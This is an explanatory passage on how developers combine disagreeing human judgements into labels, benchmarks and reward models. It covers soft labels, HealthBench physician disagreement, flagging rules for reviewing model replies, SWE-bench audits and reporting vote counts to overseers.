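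Sometimes the developer should stop well before the limit, because more replies can't correct a shared mistake or settle a question that leaves out important information. If the rice reviewers each give their own country's official advice, a hundred more replies would mainly show how many reviewers live in Britain.

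## Using the result to label data and check model outputs

After counting the rice votes, the developer might use the result as a label in a training set, a question in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) or a reason to withdraw the model's reply. How to treat the dissenting votes depends on the intended use.

### Options for a disputed item

| What the developer does | Result for the rice question | Main drawback |
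|---|---|---|
| Keeps a single label | "One day" | Nobody can see that the vote was three to two |
| Keeps a soft label | 60% "one day", 40% "four days" | Five votes give only a rough estimate of the shares |
| Drops the item | The question leaves the dataset | The dataset loses its most ambiguous questions |
| Escalates it | A food safety specialist decides | Specialists are slow and expensive |
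| Applies a default | The reply stays out of use until someone checks it | The default may end up deciding many items |

Single labels are common even when agreement is only moderate. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025), five students judged whether conversations from a reality show contained manipulation, and disagreements were settled by majority vote. The students' agreement was 0.429, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. As with SNLI, the final labels do not show which votes were close.

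Final labels can also hide where a default decided the answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes AfriHate, a collection of texts in African languages labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. In five of the languages, some texts had four annotators who split two to two, and the builders gave priority to "hate". That is reasonable if missing hate speech is the worse mistake, but a model trained on the final labels will treat those ties as clear cases.

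*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the human-labelled datasets, 34 percent used majority voting, 14 percent had someone settle the labels by hand, and 8 percent broke ties by asking extra workers or experts. For 46 percent, the paper did not clearly explain how the builders resolved disagreements. Only two papers used Dawid-Skene.

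Dropping items is less common. Of the 298 papers in which people had labelled or written the data, 46 mentioned filtering out poor items, and 29 of those used agreement to decide which ones. The sample leans towards popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues think practice across the whole field is probably worse than their figures suggest.

### How a soft label changes training

The usual penalty for a model during training is −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is each answer's share in the label and *q* is the probability the model gave that answer. A single label sets *p* to 1 for the winner and 0 for every other answer. The table compares the penalties for the rice vote.

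| Model's probability for "one day" | Penalty with the single label | Penalty with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The penalty keeps falling as the model becomes more certain if it is trained on the single label, but is lowest at 60 percent with the soft label. Training on the soft label therefore discourages the model from being more certain than the reviewers were as a group.

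A soft label is imprecise when it is based on only a few votes. If three of five people choose an answer, the 95 percent confidence interval for that answer's share in the wider population runs from about 15 to 95 percent. These errors tend to average out over thousands of items, but the label for any one item may be far off.

The shares also don't show why people disagreed. If some rice reviewers were following British advice and others American advice, a model trained on the 60–40 label would learn to express uncertainty, when asking where the user lives would be more useful. If one reviewer misread the question, the label would treat the mistake as an opinion. Klie and colleagues observe that recognizing a wrong label is often much easier than finding the one true label. A developer can therefore remove plain errors first and calculate the shares from the remaining votes.

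### What happens when disputed items are dropped

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. Reviewers disagree on 200 of them, and an expert settles those answers. Two models each get 95 percent of the undisputed questions right, but one gets 60 percent of the disputed questions right and the other gets 80 percent.

| | All 1,000 questions | Without the 200 disputed ones |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 88% | 95% |
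| Second model | 92% | 95% |

Dropping the disputed questions raises both scores and hides the difference between the models. The effect is small for SNLI, which lost only 2 percent of its pairs this way, but it can be large in fields where experts often disagree.

Leaving questions without consensus out of training data also removes the examples from which a model could learn to hedge or ask for more information. Users will ask such questions, and a model trained only on questions with agreed answers has had no training in recognising them.

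Dropping an item is still right when the item is faulty. If no answer to a question could be correct, keeping the question only adds noise to the score. But reviewers may disagree about an item because it is faulty or because it is hard, and the votes look the same in both cases.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion describes something a reply should or should not do, and another AI model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets it.

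OpenAI checked this grader against physicians, who judged some of the same replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Since 94.1 percent of cases had exactly two physicians, most disagreements were one-to-one ties, with no majority to use as the right answer.

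OpenAI therefore compared GPT-4.1 with individual physicians and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Both rates ranged from 55 to 75 percent. When two physicians disagree, any grader must disagree with one of them. If every case had two physicians who disagreed 22.5 percent of the time, even the best possible grader would match only about 89 percent of their judgements.

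Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the causes of disagreement, using labels that other physicians had given to some of the conversations:

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the conversation left out something they needed to know. This supports reviewer F, who answered that the rice limit depends on how fast the rice was cooled. Adding that detail to the question might increase agreement more than adding reviewers would. Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medical evidence was unclear, perhaps because they could agree that it was unclear. However, these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

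HealthBench also has a version called Consensus, which uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians, and a version called Hard. OpenAI reported these scores, in percent:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-5-thinking leads GPT-4o by 35 points on the full benchmark but by only 7 on the Consensus version. The gap is narrower partly because the two versions test different things, and not only because physicians agreed on the Consensus criteria. These criteria were already too easy to separate strong models well when GPT-5 came out in 2025.

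HealthBench remains a reference point for newer work, although OpenAI has since published harder and more specialised tests. OpenAI deliberately included more of the most difficult conversations in HealthBench Professional, published in 2026. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while replies written by physicians scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. In September 2026 it also published MentalHealthBench, which *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes as the work of more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

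### Preference data for training assistants

Developers also use human votes to train assistants. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score, and then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. A common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

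probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split, and a larger gap means a stronger preference.

Raters often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study of chatbot replies, in which two people agreed a little over 80 percent of the time. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of replies, that split would be roughly 89–11. In practice, some choices are probably close to unanimous and others close to even.

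Forcing a winner matters most when opinion is nearly even. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer reply 1. The score gap that matches this is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the developer asks one randomly chosen person about each of many similar pairs, replies like reply 1 win 60 percent of the time and the reward model learns about the right gap. If the developer asks several people and keeps only the majority's choice, the gap grows:

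| Raters per pair | How often reply 1 wins | Score gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 1.70 |

With more raters, the reward model becomes more certain of a preference that 40 percent of people do not share. Training then rewards the assistant more strongly for writing replies like the one the majority chose.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If one reply is clearly better and 40 percent of the choices were careless, the majority vote removes noise and the larger gap is closer to the truth. If 40 percent of users prefer a different kind of reply, the reward model should learn the smaller gap. Even then, with a single score for everyone, the assistant will usually write for the 60 percent.

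The simplest alternative is to keep the vote shares and train the reward model to predict 60 percent instead of a win. Raters can also have the option of saying that they have no preference. Some newer methods change what the developer asks or how it groups the answers:

- **Separate criteria.** HealthBench (2025) replaces the overall choice with yes-or-no questions about particular qualities of a reply. This shows what people disagree about, though physicians still split on more than a fifth of cases.
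- **Separate scores for disputed cases.** Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) suggest reporting a model's results on agreed and contested cases separately. A developer could then tell a model that is wrong from one that sides with a minority of the experts.
- **Groups of raters.** Belay and colleagues (2026) train models on the labels of groups of people who tend to agree. They tested this on labels for sentiment, emotion and hate speech, so its value for preference data is still unknown.

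### Acting on one flag or on a majority

A majority vote can be the wrong rule for finding faults in a model's replies, even if every reviewer is competent. Suppose three reviewers check each reply independently. Each notices a fault with probability 0.6 and flags a sound reply with probability 0.1.

If the developer acts on any single flag, a fault escapes only when all three miss it, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the rule catches 93.6 percent of faults. A sound reply passes only if nobody flags it, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so 27.1 percent of sound replies raise a false alarm. A majority rule, which needs at least two flags, catches 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8 percent of faults and raises false alarms on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent of sound replies.

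The last two columns assume 1,000 replies, of which 100 are faulty.

| Flags needed | Faults caught | False alarms | Faulty replies caught, of 100 | Sound replies flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 27.1% | 94 | 244 |
| 2 | 64.8% | 2.8% | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.1% | 22 | 1 |

The majority rule does so little because these reviewers miss faults much more often than they invent them. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 6 (0.6/0.1), while a reviewer's silence cuts them by only a little over half (0.4/0.9). One flag and two silences multiply the odds by 6 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 1.2, so a fault is slightly more likely than before the review even though two of the three reviewers saw nothing.

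Which rule is better depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alarm. In the table, requiring one flag instead of two catches about 29 more faults and adds about 219 false alarms, or 7.6 for each extra fault. The one-flag rule is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than 7.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were faulty, the rule would add about 84 false alarms for each extra fault caught.

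A false alarm does little harm if a flag only sends the reply to an expert. The expert would see about 338 of the 1,000 replies, and could clear the sound ones while still catching most of the faults. One flag is therefore often enough to escalate a reply, even where it would not be enough to reject it outright.

These figures assume that reviewers miss faults independently. Suppose instead that half of the faults are obvious and half are subtle, and that each reviewer catches 95 percent of the obvious ones and 25 percent of the subtle ones. Each reviewer still catches 60 percent overall, but acting on any flag catches only 79 percent of faults and requiring a majority catches 57 percent, with almost all the missed faults being subtle.

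### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark that tests whether AI models can fix real problems in open-source software, used the one-flag rule. Each task gives the model a description of a problem, and hidden tests check its solution. Some tasks were unfair. In one, the tests required an exact warning message that wasn't in the description.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how OpenAI and the benchmark's authors removed such tasks. 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. They rated how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each from 0 (no problem) to 3. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3, so a single reviewer could remove a task.

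The reviewers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent and chose 500 of the rest. It acknowledged that the rule probably removed some good tasks, but this did little harm because enough others remained.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. To check whether the score rose only because hard tasks had been removed, OpenAI compared scores on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Those scores were also higher on the new benchmark, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

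Many faulty tasks still got through. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks had problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

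In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task's tests required a function with a particular name that the description did not give. A reviewer has to imagine a correct solution with a different name to notice this, and several reviewers can easily miss the same problem. Another 18.8 percent of the tasks had tests for features that the description left out.

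The original reviewers did about as well as the three in the example. OpenAI had discarded roughly 1,160 tasks, and the reviewers missed at least 82 other faulty ones. If all the discarded tasks were faulty, the reviewers missed at least 6.6 percent of the faulty tasks, close to the 6.4 percent in the example. The true share is higher because some discarded tasks were sound. A majority rule would almost certainly have let more faulty tasks through.

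The audit also found that all the leading models OpenAI tested could recall some of the problems and solutions from training, since both were public. No review of the tasks could have prevented this. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after checking the successor's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30 percent were broken. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, forming their own view before they saw the software's analysis. They escalated disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1 percent of the benchmark), while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4 percent).

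### Whether majority labels erase minority judgements

A reviewer who flags a software test as unfair is right if the test rejects valid solutions and wrong otherwise. Disagreements are harder to settle on questions such as whether a remark is hateful, where people's backgrounds may affect what they notice and how they judge it.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that majority voting on such questions systematically silences minorities. They reviewed 346 papers about data labelling from 2020 to 2025. Several of the findings they collect support this view:

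- When a hateful remark attacks people of an annotator's own race, that annotator is more likely to flag it.
- In a study of toxic comments, changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14 percent of the verdicts.
- Disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71 percent, and local experts resolved it by discussing the context.
- Some workers suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants, because they fear losing their pay.

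The last finding suggests that some minority views disappear before anyone counts the votes. AutoMan created the same incentive by not paying workers whose answers lost the vote. Munir and colleagues also object to treating high agreement as proof of quality, because a project can raise agreement by removing the people who disagree.

This evidence shows that the choice of annotators can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how often. Munir and colleagues made no new measurements, and they selected papers partly by searching for terms such as "positionality" and "epistemic justice", which critics of majority labels are more likely to use. The 14 percent figure comes from one kind of task. In HealthBench, differences in how strictly physicians judged accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgements. Physicians share training that the general public lacks, so we can't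 infer much about either setting from the result in the other.

The best argument for a single label is that many uses require a decision, and a soft label only postpones it. If a platform later removes every post that more than half of the annotators called hateful, the result is the same as a majority vote. The soft label still lets the platform choose a different threshold and lets others see how close the vote was. Munir and colleagues also had to make such decisions when they screened papers by title and abstract, and a paper went forward if two of the three reviewers wanted to include it.

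A minority label may also be a mistake rather than the view of a minority group. One way to tell is to check whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority in the same way across many items. A shared viewpoint should produce that pattern, while mistakes should be scattered.

### Grouping annotators who agree

Belay and colleagues look for such patterns without knowing anything about the annotators except an ID number:

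1. For each pair of annotators, take the items both labelled and calculate how often they agree, with a correction for chance.
2. Sort the annotators into clusters so that those who agree most are together. The number of clusters is normally the smallest number of annotators that any item has, and preferably odd.
3. Take the majority label within each cluster.
4. Train a model to predict each cluster's label, and take a majority of its predictions as the final answer.

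For tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, this sorted 11 annotators into groups of three, three and five. Each group has one vote, so the largest cannot win just by having more members. If the rice reviewers had divided the same way in their other answers, A, B and E would form one group and C and D another. The vote would then be one to one, which describes the split between British and American advice better than three to two does.

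Belay and colleagues tested the method on 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages. The scores below are average macro F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and give every label equal weight, however rare.

| Method | Sentiment | Emotion | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 42.7 | 45.1 | 61.2 |
| A separate model for each cluster | 50.5 | 41.6 | 69.0 |
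| One model that treats the clusters' labels as a set | 55.1 | 45.7 | 73.6 |
| One model with a separate task for each cluster | 54.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 |

These gains are weaker evidence for clustering than their size suggests. In 25 of the datasets, the same few people had labelled every item, so each person counted as a cluster and no grouping took place. On the other 15, training a separate model for each cluster beat training on majority labels 11 times. It also beat training a separate model for each annotator 11 times, probably because some annotators had labelled too few items to train a model.

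Some of the majority-label models also seem to have failed to learn. A model that gave every item the most common label would score about 23.7 on Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and 47.5 on English hate speech. The models trained on majority labels scored 23.5, 26.5 and 47.4, so beating them on those datasets is weak evidence that an alternative method is better.

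The test used majority labels as the correct answers, so it shows that information about clusters can help predict the majority label, but not that the method preserves minority views. The method also ends with another majority vote. A developer who wants to preserve minority views should report each cluster's label separately.

Another compromise is to choose the panel openly. Munir and colleagues describe Jury Learning, the method behind the 14 percent figure, which predicts how a jury with a chosen makeup would judge an item. A platform could specify that half the jury must come from the group a remark targets. It would still get a single verdict, and anyone who objected could see whose judgement it had used and argue for a different panel.

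### What to report to a model's overseers

The people who decide whether to release, correct or withdraw a model seldom read the individual replies. They rely on a summary, and published summaries often omit basic facts. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of papers that had trained models on Twitter data. Of the papers that introduced new human labels, about 75 percent gave some information about who the labellers were, 55 percent reported how many there were, and none reported what crowd workers earned.

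A report on the rice question could fit in a short table. In this example, the developer had set a quorum of five votes and a two-thirds threshold in advance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? |
| Reviewers | Seven asked, six replied, one did not |
| Votes | Three for one day, two for four days, one abstention |
| Rule | At least five votes, and two-thirds of those who named a duration |
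| Result | Negative: no limit reached the threshold |
| Under a simple majority | "One day" would have passed |
| Action | Withdraw the reply "four days" until an expert has checked it |
| Strongest dissent | C and D allow four days, as official US advice does, so the reply may be right for American users |
| Unresolved | The question did not give the user's country or how fast the rice was cooled |

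The counts let the overseers apply a different rule if they think the developer chose badly. Missing answers need their own entry because they may not be random. If the reviewers who found a model's reply most worrying also needed more time, a deadline would remove their votes.

The strongest dissent is the objection that would most change the action if it were true, whether or not it has the most support. If one reviewer says that a reply could make someone ill and two others dislike its tone, the overseers need to see the first objection and the reason for it, preferably in the reviewer's own words. The report should also give the votes from before any discussion and mention whether the reviewers used the same source or an AI model.

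For a large batch, the report should give the number of items with each outcome, including those the developer dropped, escalated or decided by default. If the batch is a benchmark, the report should also give the model's score with and without the disputed items.

The report should also estimate how many of the final labels are wrong, based on a large enough sample. Klie and colleagues found that dataset builders who checked only a sample typically looked at about 200 items, and they recommend checking at least 500. If 12 of 200 labels are wrong, the true error rate could be from about 3 to 10 percent. The builders of TACRED, a dataset about how people and organisations are related, checked 300 labels and estimated that 6.7 percent were wrong. Other researchers later checked every label and put the figure at 23.9 percent.
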